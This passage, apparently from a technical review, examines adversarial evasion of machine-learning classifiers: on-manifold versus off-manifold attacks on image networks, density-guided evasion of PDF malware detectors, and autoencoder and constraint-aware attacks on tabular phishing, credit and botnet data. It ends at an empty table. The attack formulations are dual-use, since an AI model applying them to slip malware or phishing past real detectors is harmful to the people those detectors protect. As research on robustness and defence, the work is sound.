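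The angle alone is weak evidence, because a random change to 784 pixels would also typically be within about five degrees of perpendicular to a six-dimensional surface. An input filter also cannot easily use this result, because the measurement on EMNIST needs both the original image and the altered one, and Stutz and colleagues point out that a defender would not have the original.

On-manifold attacks also worked, although they were much harder to find. They made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Stutz and colleagues trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. With more training images, the networks made fewer errors on new images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often.

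The supplement plots success rates for attacks with a limited total length. On-manifold attacks succeeded at most about 40% of the time on FONTS, 10% on Fashion-MNIST and 3% on EMNIST, in plots where ordinary test error reached about 60%, 20% and 6%. Ordinary attacks reached nearly 100% on all three datasets. Against a multilayer perceptron, a simpler kind of network, they stayed near 100% regardless of the amount of training data.

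This is the best experimental case for a manifold limit. If a limit really kept attackers on the manifold, a designer could reduce evasion by collecting more data and making the classifier more accurate. Without the limit, more data would hardly help. (A success rate near 100% leaves little room for a trend to show. On CelebA, however, the average size of the change needed to fool the network didn't depend on test error either.)

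The low on-manifold success rates depend on how far the attacker may move. The supplement reports an attack that penalises large latent changes instead of forbidding them. Its on-manifold version succeeded on roughly 50% to 70% of images across the three datasets. Its success rate still rose with test error, but it succeeded on about half the images even against accurate EMNIST networks. This fits the theorems about exact limits, in which a few errors can lie within reach of many inputs.

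Attackers who couldn't see the network did much worse. When the researchers made ordinary adversarial examples for one network and tried them on another, the success rate on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST fell from 80% or more to 10% or less in some cases. On-manifold examples transferred even less often, at most about 0.4% of the time on EMNIST and 2% on Fashion-MNIST.

### How much of the vulnerability is on the manifold

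Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, extended the comparison to CIFAR-10 and to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also trained networks on each kind of attack. The table shows the share of images each network classified correctly.

| Data and training | Unaltered images | Ordinary attack | On-manifold attack |
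|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attacks in training | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Digits, ordinary attacks | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| Digits, on-manifold attacks | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| Digits, both | 98.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, no attacks in training | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, on-manifold attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |
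| ImageNet, no attacks in training | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet, on-manifold attacks | 78.1% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet, both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

A network without special training failed against both kinds of attack, and training on one kind gave little or no protection against the other. For photographs, limiting attackers to images these generators could produce would have left the undefended networks almost as vulnerable.

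The two attack columns are not directly comparable, because one attack limits the change to each pixel and the other limits the change to the latent vector. A small latent change can produce a large change in the image, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ran a second experiment in which both attacks could make changes of the same length. For each CIFAR-10 class, they calculated the directions in which its images vary most and least. An ordinary attack using all 3,072 directions reduced a standard network's accuracy to 5.3%. Accuracy was 12% when they restricted the attack to the 500 directions of greatest variation, and 22% when they restricted it to the 500 directions of least variation.

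By this measure, restricting the attacker to the main directions of variation in the data raised accuracy under attack by only about seven percentage points. Attacks along those directions were also the more dangerous of the two, because they succeeded more often and a density filter has to allow more variation there. An adversarially trained network showed the same pattern with 1,000 directions, 59% against 66%. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures, but its conclusion requires this order.) However, the manifold may have only 10 or 20 dimensions, so many of the 500 directions used to approximate it may lead off it.

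### What each kind of training improves

Stutz and colleagues found that training on on-manifold attacks made networks more accurate on new images but no more resistant to ordinary attacks. Accuracy improved most on FONTS when training images were scarce. The improvement was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator was less accurate. When they replaced the generator with rotations, shifts and similar changes chosen to fool the network, the improvement returned on both datasets. Training on ordinary attacks made learning harder, and on FONTS a network trained this way needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the same accuracy.

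The results of Xiao and colleagues support this only in part. On-manifold training raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 78.1%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 78.9%. The network may have learned misleading patterns from the images produced by the CIFAR-10 generator.

Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, use the same distinction between the effects of attacks on and off the manifold to explain why adversarial training affects image classifiers and language models differently. It makes image classifiers much more robust but less accurate. For language models such as BERT, an older model that turns a text into numbers for a classifier to use, it has brought smaller gains in robustness and little or no loss of accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues propose that attacks on image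 classifiers mostly leave the manifold at the first layer, while attacks on the first layer of BERT mostly stay on it.

To test this, they estimated the dimension of the data at each layer. Their method divides the distance from each record to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In $I$ dimensions, this ratio $\mu$ has the distribution

$$p(\mu) = I\,\mu^{-(I+1)}, \qquad \mu\geq 1$$

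so the typical ratio is about 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.07 in ten. Dividing the estimated dimension by the number of values in the layer shows how much of the available space the data fill. In image classifiers, the data filled the smallest share of the space at the first layer. In BERT they did so at the last, and altered inputs there also lay further from the main directions of variation.

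An earlier version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), compares adversarial training at the first and last layers of BERT. On Yelp reviews, an ordinary classifier was 97.0% accurate, but its accuracy averaged 8.0% under three attacks that replaced words. Adversarial training at the first layer raised average accuracy under attack to 10.6%, and adversarial training at the last layer raised it to 75.9%. The last-layer method kept accuracy on unaltered reviews at 97.0%.

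The gain in robustness is large, but off-manifold examples may not account for all of it, because the last-layer method also froze every earlier layer and used a different training procedure from the first-layer method. The evidence that on-manifold training improves accuracy is weaker. Across two language models, first-layer training raised accuracy by up to one percentage point on two datasets and lowered it by about one point on the third.

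Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, made a network's score depend mainly on chosen directions in which the data vary, rather than training the network on attacks. This also made it more robust to gradient-based attacks.

The choice of training therefore depends on how reliable the limit is. If a filter keeps inputs on the manifold, only on-manifold attacks remain. If attackers can get past the filter, the classifier needs protection against both on-manifold and off-manifold attacks. Xiao and colleagues' joint training provided this protection on digits with almost no loss in performance, but on photographs it left most images open to on-manifold attacks.

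### The region a network assigns to a class

The class regions that Salvatore and colleagues sampled contain every input that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence, whether or not it resembles a real image. They measured the dimension of each region with the participation ratio:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one direction.

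This measure gave the earlier figures of 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 10 for real photographs. The nearest-neighbour method that Altinisik and colleagues used gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where an ordinary network's regions had over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions. In CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, the images matched to a string of random letters varied in as many dimensions as those matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

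They argue that a region with more dimensions is easier to reach. In a toy model with a random starting image and an ellipsoid-shaped region, the expected squared distance between them is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

plus a term that vanishes if the ellipsoid is wide enough. Here $D$ is the number of values in an image and $d$ is the dimension of the region. With $D = 3{,}072$, this part falls from about 510 for a region of ten dimensions to 2 for one of 3,060.

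The 18 networks tested ranged from 0% to over 70% accuracy under attack. The regions of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio. In one of these networks, the deer, dog and horse regions had between 80 and 140 dimensions, and some samples from them looked like the animals. Samples from nearly all the other regions looked like noise.

Adversarial training could cause both low dimension and robustness, so the correlation between them doesn't show that reducing the dimension makes a network robust. Another network was 43% accurate under attack even though its class regions had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, so a network can gain considerable robustness while its regions still have far more dimensions than the data manifold.

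Most of the sampled images would fail even a lenient density filter, because they look like noise. But an attacker who starts from a photograph needs only the part of another class's region that lies near that photograph, and the region's overall dimension does not show how much of that part a filter would remove.

### Whether off-manifold risk is negligible

Some recent work treats off-manifold attacks as unimportant because real data almost never lie off the manifold. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, make this assumption in a proof about long-tailed data, in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. The risk they want to control is

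$$R_{\text{robust}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is the average loss when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each genuine image. They split the risk into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Since off-manifold regions contain only a tiny share $\rho$ of the data, they conclude that

$$R_{\text{off}} \le \rho\,\ell_{\max}$$

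where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss.

The bound would be correct if the classifier received random inputs from the data distribution. But in the robust risk, only the original image $x$ is random, and the attacker chooses the change $\delta$. The correct $\rho$ is the probability that the worst change to a genuine image takes it off the manifold, which can be close to 1 even if every genuine image lies on the manifold. In the loan example, a classifier with a large hidden term for errors in the instalment could classify every genuine application correctly and still misclassify an altered version of each one. Stutz and colleagues measured something close to this probability, and in many of their experiments ordinary attacks succeeded on 80% or more of images by leaving the manifold.

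The proof has another problem. During training, Xian and colleagues' method subtracts a penalty from the simulated attacker's objective when the altered image leaves the manifold:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\big(\ell(f(x+\delta),y) - \kappa\,d(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the manifold and $\kappa$ is the penalty weight. Because $d$ is never negative, this quantity can't exceed the robust risk, and it may be far lower when the worst attacks are off-manifold. Yet the theorem uses it as an upper bound on the robust risk, apart from a remainder that shrinks as $\kappa$ grows. The proof in the appendix adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. That makes the inequality trivially true, but it rewards the attacker for leaving the manifold, whereas the method penalizes this.

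The method may still work for other reasons. Xian and colleagues tested it against strong attacks that could leave the manifold, using photographs of 100 kinds of object, with 100 times as many examples in the largest class as in the smallest. Adding only the manifold penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 27.6% overall, and from 12.1% to 15.8% on the rare classes. The full method reached 34.6% overall, but another table in the paper gives 31.5% for what appears to be the same test. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the 1.7-point overall gain from the penalty.

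It is also unclear whether the penalty measures distance from a manifold at all. Xian and colleagues train a generator $G$ for each class to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\lVert G(z)-\phi(x)\rVert^2$$

where $\phi(x)$ holds the network's internal features for an image and $z$ is a random code. Nothing in the formula links a particular code to a particular image, so the best generator returns the average features of the class for every code. Taken literally, the learned manifold is a single point, and the penalty keeps altered images near the class average.

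### Errors in the learned manifold

Less extreme errors in the learned manifold affect every experiment that relies on one. Stutz and colleagues' FONTS generator sometimes drew an irregular "A" that the true process could not have produced, and most of their on-manifold examples on CelebA looked unrealistic. An attack that uses such a generator may succeed because the image is slightly off the true manifold.

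Very small errors in how a generator reproduces an image could be enough to fool a classifier. Changes of only 0.02% of an average image's length often fooled the ordinary Wide ResNet that Fawzi and colleagues tested, and a generator that compresses photographs into short codes will almost certainly reproduce them less accurately than that. Researchers can check for part of this problem by encoding and decoding unattacked images, then counting how many the classifier misclassifies.

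Generators can also make on-manifold attacks look weaker than they are. If a generator can't produce some genuine images, an attack that searches only its outputs will miss any of those images that the classifier gets wrong. Neither problem affects the FONTS experiments that used the true manifold, where on-manifold attacks also succeeded less often as test error fell. But those letters have no camera noise, and a short program can draw all of them, so their manifold is much easier to define and enforce than the manifold of photographs.

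## Attacks that imitate ordinary records

A short program can draw every letter in FONTS, but no antivirus company has a program that generates all harmless files. Companies have collections of examples instead, and an attacker can assemble her own. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used such a collection to estimate the density of legitimate files, and added that estimate to the attacker's objective so that her search favours files resembling legitimate ones. They did this because it could make the attack more likely to succeed, although no filter in their experiments required it.

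### Why an attacker would seek dense regions

The attacker starts with a malicious file $x_0$ and solves

$$\min_x\;\; \hat g(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x_0)\le d_{\max}$$

Here $\hat g$ is the detector's score, or the attacker's copy of it, and a negative score means "legitimate". The $x_i$ are legitimate files the attacker has collected. The function $k$ is largest when $x$ matches $x_i$ and falls with distance at a rate set by $h$, so the sum is high where legitimate files are common. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the sum counts relative to the score.

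With $\lambda = 0$, she only follows the slope of the score downhill. The search may then enter a region with hardly any data and get stuck where the score is flat but still positive. Training does little to determine the scores in such regions, so her copy may also disagree with the real detector there. Close to legitimate files, the copy is more reliable and the scores tend to be negative. Biggio and colleagues assume that she wants a score well below zero, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that only just crosses the boundary.

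In the main experiment, $k$ was $e^{-d/h}$ with $h = 10$, where $d$ was the total difference in keyword counts between two files. A legitimate file at a distance of 10 therefore influences the search about 55 times as strongly as one at a distance of 50. As a result, the attacker imitates the legitimate files nearest to her own file, which usually takes fewer changes than imitating an average one.

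A density filter would give the attacker nearly the same problem. If the defender accepts only files with $p(x\,|\,\text{legitimate})\ge\tau$, the standard way to minimise the score under that limit is to subtract a multiple of the density from the score. Biggio and colleagues' formula already does this, with $\lambda$ as the multiple, and a stricter $\tau$ roughly corresponds to a larger $\lambda$. The match is only approximate because the density has many peaks. An attacker who expects a stricter filter can raise $\lambda$, and she will get through if some file is both harmful and ordinary enough.

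The density term slows the attack. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues altered a 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7. Without the term, the label changed quickly, but the image hardly resembled a 7. With the term, the classifier's score fell more slowly, and the image came to look like a mixture of the two digits.

### Malicious PDF files

PDF files can contain scripts and even whole programs, which makes them a popular way to spread malware. Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs and counted how often about 100 structural keywords occurred in each. Removing an object from a PDF is likely to corrupt the file, but anyone can append a new version with more objects. The simulated attacker could therefore raise the counts but never lower them. The researchers also capped every count at 100, close to the 95th percentile, which limited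 how far the attacker could raise them.

The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files, then counted how many malicious files it missed when the attacker could add up to 50 keywords. Each test set had 500 files, about half of them benign, so 0.5% of the benign files is only one or two, and the thresholds are imprecise. They averaged their results over five random splits of the data.

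A linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted keyword counts, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 keyword additions. The attacker only had to keep adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, which marks files arranged for quick viewing online. The density term made this attack less successful because it drew the search away from the most direct path.

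The density term had the opposite effect on nonlinear detectors. A support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel scores a file by its similarity to training files, which decreases with distance. It withstood the plain attack better than the linear detector. Neural networks seemed to withstand it better still, but for many malicious files their scores were so flat that the search could hardly begin. With $\lambda = 500$, attacks succeeded significantly more often against the RBF machine, and the increase was even clearer against neural networks. Much of the networks' apparent robustness had come from the weakness of the plain attack. The same may be true of the networks that Haldar and colleagues trained for thousands of passes.

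The attacker didn't need full knowledge of the detector. In a second set of tests, she trained a copy on 100 files that she had labelled by querying the real detector. Without the density term, she succeeded only slightly less often than an attacker with full knowledge.

These 2013 detectors are simple by current standards, and Biggio and colleagues did not measure how probable the altered files were, so the experiment does not show how often they would pass a filter. But it does suggest that staying close to the data doesn't always hinder an attacker, since it helped her evade the nonlinear detectors.

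### When imitation breaks the attack

Biggio and colleagues argue that if a detector encloses the known malware and accepts everything else, an attacker can escape in almost any direction. Enclosing the legitimate files tightly instead forces the attacker to imitate them, which may be impossible because a malicious PDF must still contain a working exploit. The researchers suggest penalising a detector during training when it accepts low-density regions, though they expect this will probably raise the number of false alarms.

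*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) uses a simple example to show how much it can matter which class the boundary encloses. One legitimate record has every feature equal to 1, and one malicious record has every feature equal to 0. If the boundary fits tightly around the malicious record, the attacker can escape it by changing one feature. To get inside a tight boundary around the legitimate record, she must change every feature, and she fails if the harm depends on any of them staying at 0.

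The PDF data allow a more exact condition. Suppose a filter accepts a file only if its keyword counts differ by a total of at most $r$ from those of some known legitimate file. Since the attacker can add keywords but not remove them, the closest she can get to the legitimate file $x_i$ is

$$\sum_f \max\big(0,\; x_{0,f}-x_{i,f}\big)$$

where $f$ runs over the keywords. This is the number of keywords her original file has in excess of $x_i$. If her exploit needs three script objects and no known legitimate file has any, the excess is at least three and a filter with $r=2$ stops every version of her file. But if one legitimate file has at least as many of every keyword as hers, she can match it exactly. No filter based on these counts can then stop her without also rejecting that legitimate file.

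The filter also has to admit new harmless files, which rarely match old ones exactly. So a limit tight enough to stop the attack will admit most harmless files only if they lie closer to one another than the attacker can get to them while keeping the exploit working. Biggio and colleagues found that their attacker most often added keywords that are easy to insert and occur mainly in legitimate files. They question whether a detector can rely on a PDF's structure alone.

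Later work on other data found similar trade-offs. *Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (2019) describes classifiers that enclose a single class as inherently more robust to attack but less accurate without one. It combines an ordinary two-class classifier with one that encloses untouched images and another that encloses manipulated images. A final classifier, trained only on untouched images, makes the decision.

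How tightly a detector can fit legitimate records also depends on how much those records vary. *ROAST* (2026) simulated attacks on health data, including records from 12 people in a diabetes dataset. The anomaly detector missed more altered samples for one patient than for another. The paper suggests that altered samples may pass more easily when they resemble variation in a patient's normal data.

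Imitating ordinary inputs seems to have made the attack harmless in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026), which studies a robot that predicts future video frames before it acts. The attacker tried to corrupt those predictions, and a detector checked whether they still fitted the model's learned manifold. With 5% false alarms, the detector caught 62% of the smallest attacks and all of the two larger sizes. When the attacker also tried to lower the detector's score, the inputs could look as ordinary as clean ones, but according to the paper they then no longer corrupted the predictions. The two goals conflicted because corrupting the predictions meant moving them off the manifold. A fraudulent loan application or a phishing page has no such conflict, since it can do its damage while looking ordinary.

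### Searching through an autoencoder

Biggio and colleagues' attacker is free to leave the data and merely earns a reward for staying close. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, built the imitation into the search itself. Like the image attack by Stutz and colleagues, theirs adds a change $\delta$ to a record's code $z$ in a variational autoencoder and decodes the result as $\tilde x$. The search minimises

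$$\lambda\,\max\Big(Z(\tilde x)_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z(\tilde x)_i+\kappa,\;0\Big)+\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

where $Z(\tilde x)_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$ and $y$ is the record's true class. The first term falls to zero once another class wins by a margin of $\kappa$, and the second keeps the new code close to the old one. This is the Carlini–Wagner attack, applied to the code instead of the record. He and colleagues set $\kappa=0$, so their altered records tend to stop just past the decision boundary, where Biggio and colleagues' attacker would have kept going.

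They tested the attack on six datasets and three classifiers: a multilayer perceptron, a soft decision tree and a TabTransformer, which applies a method from language models to table columns. They compared the attack with two that change features directly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in many smaller steps.

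He and colleagues then tested whether each altered record was an outlier and combined the results into what they call the in-distribution success rate:

$$\text{IDSR} = \text{attack success rate}\times(1-\text{outlier rate})$$

The table gives their results for the multilayer perceptron.

| Data | FGSM: success | FGSM: outliers | FGSM: IDSR | Autoencoder: success | Autoencoder: outliers | Autoencoder: IDSR |
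|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 94.6% | 100% | 0% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| Forest cover types | 92.4% | 100% | 0% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 56.7% |
| Census incomes (Adult) | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| German credit | 98.7% | 78.0% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity prices | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 77.8% |
| Handwritten digits (pen strokes) | 77.0% | 0% | 77.0% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 85.8% |

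The attacks differ most in the phishing results. An outlier filter would have rejected every record that FGSM or PGD produced, so a tester who used only those attacks would have thought the filter perfect. Most of the autoencoder's records would have passed the filter and fooled the classifier.

On German credit, the autoencoder attack nearly always failed because the autoencoder reconstructed records poorly. With only 1,000 records to learn from, it got 74% of the categorical entries right when it encoded and decoded a record, so nearly three of the 11 categorical entries in an average record came out wrong. The classifier was still vulnerable, since PGD, which needs no autoencoder, had an in-distribution success rate of 70.4% on the same data.

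Even FGSM produced no outliers on the datasets of electricity prices and pen strokes. These datasets have at most one categorical feature each, while the other four have at least eight. FGSM has to round its changes to categorical features, which can easily produce combinations of values that rarely occur together. When features are numerical and changes are moderate, even a crude attack may produce records that look ordinary.

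Imitating ordinary records often required changing several features together. On the Adult dataset, the autoencoder attack altered an average of 4.7 of the 12 features. When He and colleagues added a penalty for total change, the attack's success rate fell from 51% to 29%, but it still altered about 4.6 features. They also tried undoing changes one at a time, which reduced the number of altered features in only one of their experiments. Someone filling in a bank's form would have to invent several consistent answers, possibly including a false age, and the bank might verify some of them.

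### How ordinary the altered records were

The in-distribution success rate is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of records that pass the outlier test, so it can differ from the true share of records that both fool the classifier and pass the test. If half the attacks succeed and half the records are outliers, the formula gives 25%, but the true share could be anything from 0% to 50%. The true share must lie between 80.2% and 82.2% for the phishing result, and between 34.5% and 51.0% for Adult.

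The outlier test is a bigger concern because it uses the same space of codes that the attack searches, and the attack keeps its changes there small. The test measures how far a record's code lies from the average code using the Mahalanobis distance, which *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) had proposed for this purpose. A bank's filter would probably use its own model or the raw records. Each phishing record has 86 features but a code of only 16 numbers, so the code leaves out details that another filter could check.

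A record can also be close to the average and still lie in a gap in the data. Suppose the codes of two classes form bell curves around −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average code is 0, so a record at 0 passes the test as ordinary, even though records are about 1,500 times less common there than at the centre of either class. The decision boundary probably runs through that gap, and the autoencoder attack stops close to the boundary. He and colleagues trained the autoencoder to keep the classes apart, and their plot of the phishing codes shows distinct clusters. The test may therefore have passed some records that resemble neither class.

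The printed cutoff is wrong as well. For bell-shaped codes with $k$ numbers, the *squared* Mahalanobis distance of 95% of records falls below a value called $\chi^2_{0.95}(k)$. He and colleagues compare the unsquared distance with this value:

$$\text{MD} > \chi^2_{0.95}(k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \text{MD} > \sqrt{\chi^2_{0.95}(k)}$$

For codes of 16 numbers, the printed rule allows distances up to 26.3, while the correct rule allows 5.1. For codes of eight, the limits are 15.5 and 3.9. The printed rule would hardly ever reject an ordinary record. When $k$ is 16, its limit on the squared distance is 692. The squared distance of the training codes averages $k$, so at most 16/692 of them, or 2.3%, could exceed that limit, however the data are distributed.

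The results don't settle which rule He and colleagues used. The correct cutoff should flag about 5% of unaltered, normally distributed records, so finding no outliers among 500 FGSM records on electricity prices suggests they used the looser rule. But the autoencoder attack produced 3.0% outliers on the same data, and it is hard to see how small changes to the autoencoder's latent code could have moved so many records more than 15 units from the average, as the looser rule would require. Running their published code with both cutoffs would resolve this. If they did use the looser rule, switching to the correct one could only raise the outlier rates and lower the 80.6% for phishing. They also give no outlier rate for unaltered records, which a designer would need to judge how often the filter would flag legitimate records.

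As printed, the formula for attack success also counts records that the classifier got wrong before the attack. This probably didn't inflate the German credit results, because He and colleagues seem to have attacked only records that the perceptron classified correctly. They give the sample size as 152, but other figures in the study imply that the perceptron was right on 149 of the 200 test records, and the success rates of the three autoencoder-based attacks match 14, 27 and 12 successes out of 149.

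Decoding errors are harder to rule out. On the phishing data, the autoencoder got 95.5% of categorical entries right, so decoding alone introduced an average of 1.3 errors into a record with 29 such entries. He and colleagues checked that classifiers trained on decoded records remained accurate, but they did not report how often the attacked classifiers mislabelled records that had been decoded but not attacked. Some of the 98% success rate may therefore come from poor decoding.

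*TabAttackBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark with the same lead author, used the correct cutoff and applied the test to the features themselves. On electricity prices, it counted 60% to 88% of the records from FGSM, PGD and a similar attack as outliers, compared with none in the newer study. The attacks also differed in how far they could move each feature, which probably explains part of the gap. *TabAttackBench* allowed 0.3 of the feature's full range, while the newer study allowed 0.5 standard deviations, a much smaller step for most features.

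The benchmark's results for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack are more worrying for a defender. On electricity prices, this attack fooled three of the four classifiers almost every time, and only 2% to 9% of its records were outliers. It looked for the smallest change that worked, without modelling the data, and the decision boundary was close enough to ordinary records that these changes rarely produced outliers. On breast cancer measurements, 67% to 93% of the records from this attack and DeepFool were outliers. The benchmark suggests that those data may be so tightly clustered that even a small change turns a record into an outlier.

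A defender could also use a stricter test that compares a record only with honest records of the class the classifier assigns to it. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, and DensityFlow makes a similar comparison for explanations. The test by He and colleagues pools all classes, so it could miss a record that stands out only within its assigned class. But an attacker can prepare for the class-specific test too, because the density term of Biggio and colleagues rewards similarity only to the legitimate class.

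A defender may also be able to detect someone who submits many altered records from the records' overall distribution. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) attacked a classifier of network traffic with a method designed for images. The altered records had about 800 cases of each connection state, which was very different from the distribution in the original traffic. A defender who counted connection states could notice this even if every record looked possible by itself. Counting would not help against an applicant who submits a single form.

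### Whether the true class stayed the same

He and colleagues count an attack as successful if the new label differs from the original record's true class. They did not check the altered record's true class. Suppose an attack replaced each record with a genuine record from another class. A classifier that never errs would label every replacement correctly, yet the attack success rate would be 100% by this formula. About 95% of the replacements would pass a correctly set outlier test, so the in-distribution success rate would be about 95%.

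The penalty on $\delta$ discourages such large moves but doesn't prevent a record from changing class. The autoencoder uses one decoder for all classes, and Stutz and colleagues found that this allowed some altered images to cross into another class even after small changes. The risk is clearest for the pen strokes, where an attack that reshapes a 3 until the classifier calls it an 8 may have turned it into a real 8 if the strokes look like those of real digits.

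False answers on a loan application don't change whether the applicant will repay, so using them to get approved is a real evasion. But if the answers exactly match a reliable payer's record, no classifier could tell the two applicants apart from the form alone, so the attack's success is little evidence of a flaw in the classifier.

Phishing falls in between. A page that steals passwords is a phishing page however ordinary its features are, but He and colleagues changed lists of 86 numbers and built no pages. Some combinations of those numbers may be impossible to produce on a working phishing site. Biggio and colleagues had a better reason to think that the true class stayed the same, because their attacker could only add objects to a PDF and the exploit remained inside. To show the same for phishing, someone would have to build the altered pages and check that they still collect passwords.

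## Attacks under range limits and validity rules

An altered record can belong to a working phishing page only if some page could produce it. For example, no page can have 100% of its links empty and 20% of its links leading to other sites, though each figure is possible on its own. Testers limit simulated attacks to rule out such records, but a classifier's measured robustness then also depends on how well the attack works within those limits.

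### From ranges to relations

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of limit. The table applies them to the imaginary bank whose loans all run for 36 months at 1% interest a month.

| Limit | Example from credit data | Altered record that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Yearly income lies between £6,000 and £250,000 | An income of £900,000 |
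| Fixed or one-way feature | The bank sets the interest rate; the number of accounts ever opened can only rise | A rate of 0.8% |
| Data type | The number of accounts is a whole number | 6.4 accounts |
| Relation | Open accounts can't exceed total accounts; the loan, rate and term determine the instalment | An £8,000 loan with the instalment for £10,000 |

One-way features also occur in security data. In the botnet data that Simonetto and colleagues used, an attacker can add network connections but can't remove any.

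Suppose an applicant's record shows a £10,000 loan, a £332 instalment and 14 accounts, six of them open. An attack lowers the loan to £8,000 and raises the number of open accounts to 15. Every number is still within its range and of the right type, so a filter that checks only ranges and types accepts the record. But the record now has more open accounts than total accounts, and its instalment is still £332, when the instalment for an £8,000 loan is £266.

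To find records without such faults, an attack needs a measure of how badly a record breaks a relation. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, turn each relation into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it:

$$a\le b:\;\; \max(0,\,a-b), \qquad\qquad a=b:\;\; |a-b|$$

The altered record has a penalty of 1 for the accounts and 66 for the instalment. An attack can lower these penalties step by step while it looks for a record that the classifier mislabels.

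Many published attacks don't enforce all the validity rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that proposed attacks on tabular classifiers. The attacker had to respect ranges or data types in 38 of them, leave certain features unchanged in 33, and preserve relations between features in 28. Only 13 studies applied all three limits. Some relied on a generative model to reproduce the relations, but according to the review such models often fail to do so, and up to 99% of their samples can break a rule.

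That figure comes from *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian and colleagues, 2024) and describes synthetic records rather than attacks. It is still relevant to attacks that search through a generative model, such as the autoencoder attack by He and colleagues, because the records they decode may also break validity rules.

### The same classifiers with and without the rules

The strongest evidence that validity rules protect classifiers comes from attacks that ignore the rules. *TabularBench* attacked each of its neural networks twice, once ignoring the rules and once obeying them. Both times, it counted an altered record that broke a rule as a failed attack. On the credit data, the attack that ignored the rules had no measurable effect on any of the five normally trained networks. This is probably because the data contain exact equations, such as the instalment formula, and changing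 the loan amount alone breaks that formula.

The rule-abiding attack was Constrained Adaptive Attack, which has two stages. The first follows the slope of

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\;-\;\sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss. After each step, the program recalculates any feature that an equation determines, so if the loan changes, the instalment changes with it. It makes ten steps from the original record and ten from a random record nearby, and halves the step size when progress stalls.

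If this fails, the second stage runs a genetic algorithm. It combines and mutates a population of altered records for 100 generations, selecting those that come closest to three goals: a wrong label, a small change and no broken rules.

The table shows how many bad loans, phishing addresses or botnet records each network detected. RLN, VIME, STG, TabNet and TabTransformer are neural network designs for tabular data. The last two columns show results for networks hardened by adversarial training.

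| Data and network | Normal training: no attack | Normal: attack ignores rules | Normal: attack obeys rules | Hardened: no attack | Hardened: attack obeys rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
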